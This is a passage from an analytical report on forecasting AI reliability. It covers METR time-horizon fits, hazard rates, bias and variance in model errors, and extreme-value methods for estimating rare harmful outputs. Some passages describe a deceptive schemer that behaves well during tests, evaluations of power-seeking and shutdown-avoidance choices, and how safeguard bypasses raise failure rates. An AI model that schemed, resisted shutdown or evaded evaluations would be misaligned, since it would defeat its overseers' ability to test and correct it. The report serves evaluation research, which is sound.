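Even a correct profile doesn't explain how a model produces its answers. Two models can have the same ability in mathematics even if one has learned a general method and the other has memorised many kinds of problem. Zhou and colleagues also point out that two similar wordings of a question can receive the same ratings but lead a model to different answers. A forecast based on those ratings gives both wordings the same chance of success, so predicting the difference requires other evidence, possibly from the model's internal computation.

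## Estimating how reliability falls as tasks get longer

For task length, forecasters can use METR's time horizons instead of a rated scale. A 50% horizon is the task length at which a system fails half the time, which is too often for most users. Users need to know how long a task can be before the success rate drops below 80%, 95% or 99%, and that depends on how the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

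### How METR fits the curve

METR models the probability p that a system passes a task that takes humans time t as logit(p) = β(ln h − ln t). For each system, it chooses the horizon h and slope β that make the system's observed passes and failures most probable. The curve is called log-logistic because it is logistic in the logarithm of time.

*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) explains how the fit accounts for similarity between tasks. The roughly 230 tasks belong to about 80 families, and METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To estimate the margin of error, METR repeatedly picks families at random, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve to each selection.

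The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on short tasks affect estimates for long ones. METR demonstrated this by counting all of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model had failed a few very easy tasks, and such failures are almost impossible under a steep logistic curve, so the original fit was shallow. Without those failures the curve became steeper, which shortened the 50% horizon but almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

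An 80% horizon is therefore a point on a fitted curve, not a separate measurement. METR points out that this horizon can even fall when a system gets better at tasks it solves only 20% of the time.

### From a 50% horizon to an 80% or 99% horizon

On this curve, the horizon at a success rate of q is

t = h / (q/(1 − q))^(1/β)

A system with a 50% horizon of 300 minutes and a slope of 0.8 has an 80% horizon of about 53 minutes, because the odds at 80% success are 4, and 300 divided by 4^1.25 (about 5.7) is about 53. Its 99% horizon is only about one minute, because the odds at 99% success are 99, and 300 divided by 99^1.25 (about 312) is about 1.

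Other curves through the same 50% point give different estimates. The simplest assumes a constant hazard, meaning that a run that has not yet failed is equally likely to fail in each minute of the task, measured in human time. Success then halves with every extra 300 minutes, and the horizon at success rate q is h × ln q / ln 0.5, where h is the 50% horizon. This gives 97 minutes at 80% and 4.4 minutes at 99%.

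A Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last, allows the hazard to change:

p = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. The hazard falls over time if κ is below 1, stays constant if κ is 1, and rises if κ is above 1. The table uses a κ of 0.6, the low end of the range that Hamilton (2026) estimated for leading models.

| Required success rate | Log-logistic, slope 0.8 | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 |
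|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78 hours | 17 hours | 37 hours |
| 50% | 5 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| 80% | 53 minutes | 97 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 95% | 7.6 minutes | 22 minutes | 3.9 minutes |
| 99% | 1.0 minute | 4.4 minutes | 16 seconds |

The three 80% horizons differ by about a factor of two, but the longest 99% horizon is 17 times the shortest. Existing data aren't enough to determine which curve to use. Hamilton fitted the Weibull and log-logistic curves to METR's results for 14 language models, and each curve fitted better for seven of them.

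The choice of curve also affects forecasts of when systems will become dependable. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates that time horizons double every 4.3 months if growth is exponential. With a constant hazard, the 99% horizon will reach 300 minutes about 2.2 years after the 50% horizon does, if that rate continues and the curve keeps its shape. The delay is 3.0 years with the log-logistic curve and 3.6 years with the Weibull curve.

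### How far the data support these horizons

METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Even then, a system with a true success rate of 99% would fail only about three tasks in each range. Three failures in 300 are compatible with a failure rate from 0.2% to 2.9%. Faulty tasks would also have to be much rarer than one in 100. If 2% of the tasks were impossible at every length, no system could reach 99%, so every estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

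METR has enough data to estimate 80% horizons, but the estimates depend on which curve it fits. When METR tried other reasonable curves, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%. A logistic curve with the same slope for every system best predicted results on task families left out of the fit, so estimating a separate slope for each system seems to add more noise than information.

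The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. METR relies on expert estimates for 29% of the tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian, and uses them more often for long tasks. A statistician who works with METR said in a comment on Moss's post that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had timings from people.

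The longest recorded times are probably too long on average, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. METR's rough correction for this noise lowers the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30% and raises their 80% horizons by about 20%. Both figures are very uncertain. The true reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%, and the true increase anywhere from zero to 50%.

### Uneven difficulty

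METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a flexible curve, shared by all 26 AI systems in their data, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Their models predicted results on left-out task families better than the shared-slope logistic curve did on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement was for systems with 50% horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves were almost the same.

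The flat stretch can still matter for a strong system that has to be very reliable, because the 95% horizon in the example, 7.6 minutes, lies inside it. If such a system solved 94% of two-minute tasks and 93% of 30-minute tasks, raising the required success rate from 93% to 94% would cut its horizon from 30 minutes to two, even though tasks of those two lengths would be almost equally hard.

Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Moss fitted METR's data with an item response model in which each task had its own difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

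With so much variation, an 80% horizon of one hour can mean two things. The system might solve a typical one-hour task 80% of the time, or it might succeed on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen one-hour tasks. Suppose one-hour tasks come in three equally common kinds, and the system solves the middle kind 80% of the time. If its odds of success are ten times better on the easy kind and ten times worse on the hard kind, it solves 98% of the easy tasks and 29% of the hard ones. Its average is only 69%, because its success rate is 18 points above 80% on the easy tasks but 51 points below on the hard ones. If it instead solves the middle kind 50% of the time, the three rates are 91%, 50% and 9%, which still average 50%.

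Moss found that 80% horizons were about a tenth as long for random tasks as for typical ones, and concluded that METR's figures were about ten times too long. METR's 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 15 minutes, while Moss estimated 21 minutes for typical tasks and 0.8 minutes for random ones.

People who work on METR's analysis disputed this in the comments. METR's curve uses all the tasks of each length, including the unusually hard ones, so it should already be close to the random-task horizon. One commenter had built a similar model that also averaged over difficulty, and its 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice METR's. The commenter suspected that Moss's model had treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

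METR's later comparison of curves is a more direct check. One method averages a system's success on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length, which measures success on random tasks without modelling their difficulty. Across all reasonable methods, the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 varied by only about a factor of two, so a tenfold error is unlikely, at least for that model.

### The half-life hypothesis

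In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that AI agents have a roughly constant hazard. Each agent's half-life would then equal its 50% horizon, and doubling a task's length would square the chance of success. An agent that completes one day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time. This pattern would arise if long tasks consisted of many steps and agents rarely recovered from a failure at any of them.

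The constant-hazard curve fitted METR's early data about as well as the log-logistic curve, though it has one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the constant-hazard curve predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, close to METR's 15.

People's success rate fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which would imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting mistakes, but noted that mixing people of different abilities could produce the same pattern.

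Hamilton then fitted Weibull curves and found that the shape parameter κ was below 1 for every model, which suggested that the hazard falls during a task. κ was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. On this view, an agent that has survived the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second hour than it was in the first.

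Ord also noted that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as the log-logistic curve does, a wider gap than in the table above. He thought the Weibull curve slightly more plausible in advance, but called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

### Why one curve can't reveal the hazard within a task

Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that these fits do not establish a falling hazard. A success curve compares different tasks, so its shape depends on how the tasks differ as well as on what happens during each one.

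The table shows an invented case with equal numbers of hard and easy tasks at every length. Each kind has a constant hazard, with a half-life of one hour for hard tasks and eight hours for easy ones.

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average success in one run | Average chance that two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 92% | 71% | 55% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 84% | 55% | 38% |
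| 4 hours | 6% | 71% | 38% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 50% | 25% | 13% |

Doubling the task length from two hours to four reduces the success rate from 55% to 38%. If every task had the same constant hazard, doubling the length would square the rate, reducing it to 30%. The average curve therefore looks as if the hazard were falling, although it is constant in every task. As tasks get longer, nearly all the remaining successes come from the easy ones, which had a low hazard from the start.

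Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao later worked out exactly which hazards are compatible with a given curve. In Zhao's model, each single task has a Weibull curve with shape w. The hazard within the task falls if w is below 1 and rises if w is above 1. A log-logistic curve with slope β can arise from any w that is at least β, and a Weibull curve with shape κ can arise from any w that is at least κ.

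A slope of 0.8 is therefore compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard. All three can produce the same curve, so collecting more tasks with one run each would not distinguish them. Likewise, the value of 0.37 for people means only that their w is at least 0.37. A log-logistic slope above 1 would be more informative, because in this model it requires a rising hazard. The slope is above 1 when the 80% horizon is longer than a quarter of the 50% horizon.

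### What repeated runs add

Repeating a task keeps its difficulty the same, which helps separate differences between tasks from luck within a run. The usual measure is pass^k, the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed. In the invented case, two runs of a two-hour task both succeed 38% of the time, as often as one run of a four-hour task, which is characteristic of a constant hazard.

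The general rule takes one line to derive. In Zhao's model, the chance of solving a task of length t is exp(−Z(t/s)^w), where Z is larger for harder tasks. The chance that two independent runs both succeed is the square of this:

exp(−2Z(t/s)^w) = exp(−Z(2^(1/w) × t/s)^w)

The probability that two runs at length t both succeed therefore equals the probability that one run succeeds at 2^(1/w) times that length. The next table applies this rule to a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8, at the length where one run succeeds half the time.

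| Within-task shape w | Hazard during the task | Length at which one run succeeds as often as both | Two runs both succeed | Chance of a second success after a first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falling | 2.38 times as long | 33.3% | 67% |
| 1 | Constant | 2 times as long | 36.5% | 73% |
| 2 | Rising | 1.41 times as long | 43.1% | 86% |

A rising hazard goes with more consistent results. When the hazard rises, success on any one task falls steeply with length, so the average curve can stay shallow only if tasks differ greatly in difficulty. The outcome then depends more on the task than on luck. In the extreme case, the system solves each task either every time or never, so if it solves half the tasks, two runs on the same task both succeed 50% of the time.

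The differences between these percentages are small. With two runs per task, reducing the standard error to half the gap between 36.5% and 43.1% would take about 220 tasks of the same length. METR has about that many tasks across all lengths, so an analysis has to combine different lengths and use more than two runs per task.

Repeated runs of the same task tend to agree. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if runs were independent and followed the shared-slope logistic curve, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an earlier test in which GPT-4o solved 61% of retail tasks in a single run and 25% in all eight runs. If every task had the same 61% chance of success in each run, only about 2% would have been solved all eight times.

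This agreement makes a system more dependable on repeated work than its average success rate suggests. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis, which found that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If that ratio holds for the system with the 300-minute horizon, the length would be just over two hours, compared with only 37 minutes if all tasks of the same length had the same chance of success.

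A user who plans to repeat one kind of task should therefore test that task instead of relying on the horizon. It takes 59 straight successes to rule out a success rate below 95% at the 95% confidence level. For the same reason, retrying a failed task helps less than the average success rate suggests.

### The hazard in METR's repeated runs

Zhao applied this method to METR's public results from two versions of its task suite, which have 170 and 228 tasks. For each system, Zhao estimated 1/w, which is above 1 if the hazard falls during a task and below 1 if it rises. None of the main analyses gave a 95% interval entirely above 1, so the repeated runs gave no clear evidence of a falling hazard.

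There was some evidence of a rising one. The table shows how many systems with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes had intervals entirely below 1.

| Runs or tasks used | 170-task suite | 228-task suite |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with timings from people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated times | not available | 0 of 6 |

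Comparing runs from different batches, which started at different times, guards against faults shared within a batch. If a server fault made several runs fail together, their results would agree for a reason unrelated to the task, and the hazard would appear to rise. The comparison doesn't remove this error if the same fault affects several batches. Zhao also tested directly for such links between runs and found none, but the test was weak. In simulations with a true correlation of 0.1, it detected the link at most 13% of the time.

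The results on the 228-task suite depend heavily on how METR obtained the human times. The median estimate of 1/w was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with only the timed tasks and 0.98 with only the estimated ones, although the sets of systems differed. Smaller samples widen the intervals but don't explain why the medians moved towards 1. Zhao suggests that errors in the human times or differences between the kinds of task might be responsible, but doesn't identify either as the cause.

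On the smaller suite, the evidence of a rising hazard for o3 and GPT-5 came from their ordinary success curves as well as from repeated runs. The curves had slopes of about 1.07 and 1.11, which imply a rising hazard in Zhao's model. On the larger suite, the slopes were about 0.90 and 0.79, which are compatible with the hazard moving in any direction, so changing the set of tasks was enough to remove this part of the evidence.

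The method also assumes that the distribution of task difficulty is the same at every length, that the average success curve is log-logistic, and that METR's choice of which tasks to rerun did not distort the results. Zhao could not verify these assumptions from the data. The intervals are not corrected for the large number of comparisons.

A value of w above 1 may mean that the hazard rises as an agent works, but this interpretation assumes that a four-hour task behaves like a two-hour task that continues for another two hours. METR never observed the same task at two lengths, so its data can't test that assumption. w could also be above 1 because difficulty increases faster than human completion time, for example if longer tasks need more difficult ideas from the start.

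The work is a single-author preprint. Zhao reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, wrote the code and drafted the text, while the author checked the proofs and results. The rule for two runs is easy to verify, as shown above, but the data analysis involves many more choices and needs independent replication. For now, there is strong evidence against inferring a falling hazard from Weibull fits and only tentative evidence that the hazard rises.

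The distinction matters to a forecaster who wants to extend a particular task. Suppose an agent completes a one-hour version 90% of the time, and the two-hour version is more of the same work. Its chance of completing the two-hour version is 85% if w is 0.6, 81% if the hazard is constant and 66% if w is 2. For a random two-hour task, the forecaster can use the ordinary success curve without knowing w.

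### Observing the steps

Zhao recommends experiments that observe the same task at several lengths. Experimenters could run the first hour of a task, the first two hours and the whole task, many times each. They could also insert a mistake into the record of an attempt and check whether the agent corrects it, which shows recovery, or makes more mistakes than it would have with a clean record. The latter is self-conditioning, in which a model's own earlier errors lead to new ones.

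Zhao cites *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2026) as one of several experiments that either check each step for mistakes or give a system one task at different lengths. Step accuracy is useful to forecasters because small gains in it can greatly extend the length of task a system can finish. If every step must be right and errors are independent, a model with 99% step accuracy has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one with 99.9% has an even chance of completing 693. A test of single steps may therefore look saturated while the length of task the system can finish is still growing tenfold.

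Self-conditioning would break the assumption of a constant error rate. Consider a task that survives one slip but not two, and an agent that slips on 1% of steps. The hazard starts at zero, since no run can fail on the first step, and reaches about 0.1% per step after 10 steps and 0.5% after 100. If the first slip raises the chance of another to 5% per step, the hazard reaches 0.4% after 10 steps and 1.0% after 100. Because the hazard rises in both cases, a rise alone would not prove self-conditioning, but comparing attempts with and without an inserted mistake would.

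Khanal and colleagues scored longer tasks by subtask, with three to six subtasks per task and partial credit for each one completed correctly. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. Each model ran each task three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 completed attempts.

In software engineering, the average score was 0.90 on tasks that take people up to five minutes and 0.44 on tasks that take two hours or more. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A curve fitted to software tasks would therefore give poor forecasts for document work, even when the tasks take people equally long.

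These scores can't show whether the hazard changes within a task. The short and long tasks were different tasks, as in METR's suite, and the subtasks ran from easiest to hardest. An agent might therefore fail more often near the end because the work had become harder, even if its earlier mistakes had no effect.

Khanal and colleagues also tried to detect "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress. Their detector flags a sudden increase in the variety of tools used over five steps. They found the highest meltdown rates, up to 19%, in the strongest models, and attribute this to the models' more ambitious strategies. The detector may miss an agent that keeps repeating the same call, because that reduces variety, and it may flag an agent that has good reason to switch between tools. A forecaster would need to check these warnings against the runs' outcomes before using them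 to predict failure.

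## Forecasting the kind of failure and the rate of rare failures

Forecasters need more than a success rate to predict how a system will fail or how often a rare failure will occur. A system that succeeds on 90% of attempts may repeat one mistake in the other 10% or make a different one each time, and the success rate is the same either way. A success rate measured on a thousand tasks also gives little information about a failure that happens once in a million uses.

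### Bias and variance in a model's errors

Statisticians split error into two parts. Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this split to repeated runs of one model on the same questions:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

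The totals cover every question in the test. Error-incoherence is 0 if the model answers each question the same way every time, and close to 1 if nearly all its error comes from scatter.

Suppose two models take a test many times, with ten questions and four options per question. Model X always gets the same six questions right and always picks the same wrong option on each of the other four. Model Y has a 60% chance of getting any question right on each attempt, and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. To calculate the split, we write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. The squared distance from the right answer is then 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one.

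| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 40% | 40% |
| Average squared error | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Squared bias | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.59 |
| Error-incoherence | 0% | 73% |
| Chance that a second attempt corrects a wrong answer | 0% | 60% |

Model X misses the same four questions on every attempt, so its next failures are predictable, but asking it again never helps. Model Y misses different questions each time, and nobody can predict which ones it will miss next. But its most common answer to each question is correct, so choosing that answer from many attempts would bring its score close to 100%.

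On a task graded pass or fail, a system that passes with probability p has an error of 1 − p, a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. Over a whole test, error-incoherence is the chance that a fresh run passes a task that an earlier run failed.

#### Tasks, models and results

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open Qwen3 family. The tests included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objectives. On the science and knowledge questions, they varied both the worked examples in the prompt and the random sampling. Their main results use a version of the split designed for probabilities,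 but the squared version gave similar results.

The clearest pattern was that error-incoherence rose with reasoning length in every setting when the group sorted questions by how long the models reasoned about them. Questions that need more reasoning also tend to be harder, so the group compared runs on the same question. Runs longer than the median for that question were much less consistent than shorter ones, although their accuracy was about the same. Larger reasoning budgets had a smaller, opposite effect, slightly lowering error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

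*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a forum post, offers a different explanation for the comparison within questions. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the answer options than a short one, which would be a property of the questions, not the models. This objection affects the explanation more than the forecast, because an unusually long run on similar questions would still suggest that another run might give a different answer.

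Model size predicted error-incoherence poorly. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their error-incoherence was lower on easy questions but the same or higher on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. The group also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. In these models, bias fell faster than variance as size increased, so error-incoherence rose.

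Combining several answers reduces variance but not bias. If variance makes up 80% of a model's error, averaging four independent answers cuts the total error by 60% and leaves variance as half of what remains. Tests that combined up to 32 o4-mini answers at a time followed this pattern. Combining answers is less useful for agents, which often can't undo an action and try again.

The experiments date from the summer of 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated them on the much stronger models of late 2026.

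The result also depends on what evaluators vary between runs. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested 23 model configurations on moral questions asked in several forms. In the median configuration, the form of the question accounted for about 90% of the variation in answers, and repeated sampling for about 10%. A model can therefore look consistent when evaluators repeat the exact prompt but change its answer when a user words the question differently, so evaluators should vary prompts in the ways users will.

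### Inconsistent errors and the question of goals

Many researchers worry about misalignment, in which an AI system competently pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. Hägele and colleagues argue that if variance dominates the errors of advanced systems, their failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The idea comes from Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a member of the group, who suggested that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently.

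In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the forum user RobertM objects that the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. It would rate a very capable model with tiny errors as highly incoherent if most of those errors came from variance, and a broken program that always printed the same answer as perfectly coherent. One of the researchers replied that the capable model would still be the safer kind, because any unintended goal it pursued would vary across runs and over time.

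That reply is weak when failures are rare. Suppose a model answers correctly 99% of the time and picks the same wrong option the other 1%. Its error-incoherence is 99.0%, compared with 99.3% if it spread its mistakes evenly over three wrong options. The measure is therefore nearly the same for a model that occasionally repeats one harmful act and a model that occasionally makes random mistakes. To tell them apart, evaluators would have to compare the failures with one another.

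RobertM also raises the case of a deceptive schemer, a system that behaves well in tests so that it can pursue another goal later. Its errors in testing would be ordinary mistakes, so it would look incoherent but friendly. The researcher answers that a schemer consistently brings about an outcome its developers don't want, which counts as bias. This is true once the schemer acts on its goal, but a test can measure that bias only if the schemer does so during the test.

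Commercial pressure is another reason to doubt that advanced systems will be incoherent. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein's original post, argues that less coherent systems will struggle to compete with more coherent ones. Replying to a similar argument from RobertM, the researcher says that developers work hard to reduce total error but don't particularly try to control how the remaining error divides between bias and variance.

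A commenter on RobertM's post made the best case for the group's interpretation. A system with strong general abilities and a wrong goal should fail consistently, because it could usually work out the best route to that goal. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that a system is not of this kind. But the commenter also called the results "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI, which seems fair given the tests used.

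Hägele and colleagues have since revised their blog post to limit its claims to errors and to describe the relationship between coherence and model intelligence as inconsistent. RobertM had complained that the original emphasised the cases in which larger models were less coherent. One member of the group said the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

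Even a correct measurement of variance doesn't identify its cause. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* points out that an agent may lose track of something it read earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or have all the information and still choose badly. The post suggests repeating the key information just before the decision, then giving the agent a way to ask for more. If failures continued after both changes, that would suggest the agent was choosing badly. The post reports no results from these tests, but such results would help forecasters predict which failures a better harness could prevent.

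### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose each query to a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a particular failure. A test with 1,000 queries has only a 0.1% chance of revealing it. Over ten million queries after release, the failure will happen ten times on average, and the chance that it happens at least once is above 99.99%. Measuring such a low rate directly would take far more queries than most evaluations include.

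Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method for forecasting rare failures from near misses. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a response to it will show a particular behaviour, such as giving dangerous instructions. A query with a probability of one in 1,000 is closer to causing a failure than one with a probability of one in a million, even if neither causes a failure in the test. Evaluators can estimate this probability by sampling many responses. If the behaviour is producing a specific phrase, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to the phrase's tokens.

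Many requests that a model answers safely once still have some chance of producing a harmful answer, so testing one answer per request can miss both the size of the risk and differences between models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to bypass their safety training. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B always chose the most probable next token, each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

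#### Why the highest probabilities matter most

Suppose users send a million queries. One query in 100,000 has an elicitation probability of 10%, and the rest have a probability of one in 100 million. On average, the ten risky queries will cause one failure, and the other 999,990 will cause about 0.01 in total. Nearly all the risk comes from ten queries, but a test with 1,000 queries has only a 1% chance of including one like them.

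Low probabilities can also add up. A million queries with a one-in-a-million chance each have a 63% chance of causing at least one failure. In general, if users send n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

A forecaster therefore needs to estimate how high the elicitation probabilities will go among queries that nobody has tested.

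### The extreme-value forecast

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in large samples. To apply it, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries whose scores are higher than ψ. For a wide class of distributions, ln S becomes nearly a straight line among the highest scores:

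ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that one query in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ:

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

They then convert the score back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

In an invented test with 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.01%. The line through these two points (a = −5.68, b = −19.5) gives the forecasts in the last three rows.

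| Rarity of the query | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

In this example, each tenfold increase in rarity reduces −ln p by a third. A small change in the test result can greatly change the forecast. If the one-in-1,000 query had a probability of 0.003% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for one query in 100,000 would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%.

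#### Measured accuracy

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each query, they measured how likely two Claude models, before and after post-training, were to produce a specific harmful sentence. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

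The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when 900 queries were used to forecast the highest value among 90,000. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. The usual forecast was useful, but if 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average to produce an error that large.

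A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make a system look safer than it is.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic test, sampling whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In three-quarters of cases, the method correctly predicted whether that probability would exceed 50%.

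To test forecasts of unwanted actions, the researchers used multiple-choice questions on subjects such as seeking power and avoiding shutdown. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and forecast the model's highest probability of picking the unwanted action under any prompt. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. Where no prompt in the test set had raised the probability above 50%, the errors were 14 and 18 points respectively, so the advantage was smaller in the cases where developers most need a forecast.

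These experiments extended the line by up to about three orders of magnitude. A forecast from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would extend it by six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but checking this would require millions to billions of queries.

#### Estimating low probabilities with fewer samples

The forecast requires an elicitation probability for each of the highest-risk test queries, and estimating it by sampling whole responses takes a lot of compute. If the probability is one in a billion, it takes a billion samples, on average, to get one example. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where ordinary sampling is impractical.

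Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of responses needed. They sample from a modified version of the model that fails more often, then weight each response by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. Suppose a particular harmful response has a probability of 0.01% in the original model and 10% in the modified one. The modified model will produce it about ten times in 100 samples. Each counts as 0.001 of a failure, giving an estimate of 10 × 0.001/100, or 0.01%. The original model would produce it about once in 10,000 samples.

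In the group's tests, importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The group also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift a query's elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude, so one query's probability poorly predicts how the model will respond to a rewording of the same request. However, the group accurately predicted average and worst-case risk on other queries by combining estimates from a whole set of queries with extreme-value theory.

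### When the forecast fails

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the extreme-value forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. It measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

In one example, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others. The forecast was about 60 times too low, even though they had divided the prompts at random and extended the line by less than a factor of ten. They chose this example to illustrate a large error, so it isn't typical, but it shows that the method can fail badly over a short range even when the test prompts and later prompts come from the same source.

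Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three sources:

- **Chance.** The ten highest scores vary from one test set to another. With the usual way of fitting the line, this tends to make forecasts too high, which may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low.
- **Curvature.** The highest scores may not follow a straight line. If scores rise faster than the line among rarer queries, the forecast is too low. If they rise more slowly, it is too high.
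- **A missing kind of query.** The line describes only the kinds of query in the test set. If a rare and much riskier kind is missing, the forecast is too low.

In the earlier example, ten queries in a million are risky, so a test with 1,000 queries would probably contain only safe ones. No line drawn through the scores of those safe queries would reveal the risky ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly divide training inputs into a small set and a large one, forecast the highest scores in the large set from the small one, and train the model to reduce the forecast error.

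In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error on new inputs by a factor of about 60. With a simulated agent that had to avoid traps, it reduced the error by a factor of 14. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the error for one small model by a median factor of 3.3. The method needs examples of the rare inputs during training, so evaluators can't rely on it for kinds of failure they didn't think to include.

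The forecast is least reliable when users' queries differ systematically from the test queries. Jones and colleagues drew both sets from the same source and did not study this problem. In the example with a million queries, suppose a new way to get around the model's safeguards spreads online, and risky queries rise from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. The expected number of failures would rise from one to about 100, although the model hasn't changed. People who attack a system also adapt their queries to its weaknesses, so these will not resemble a random sample of past queries.

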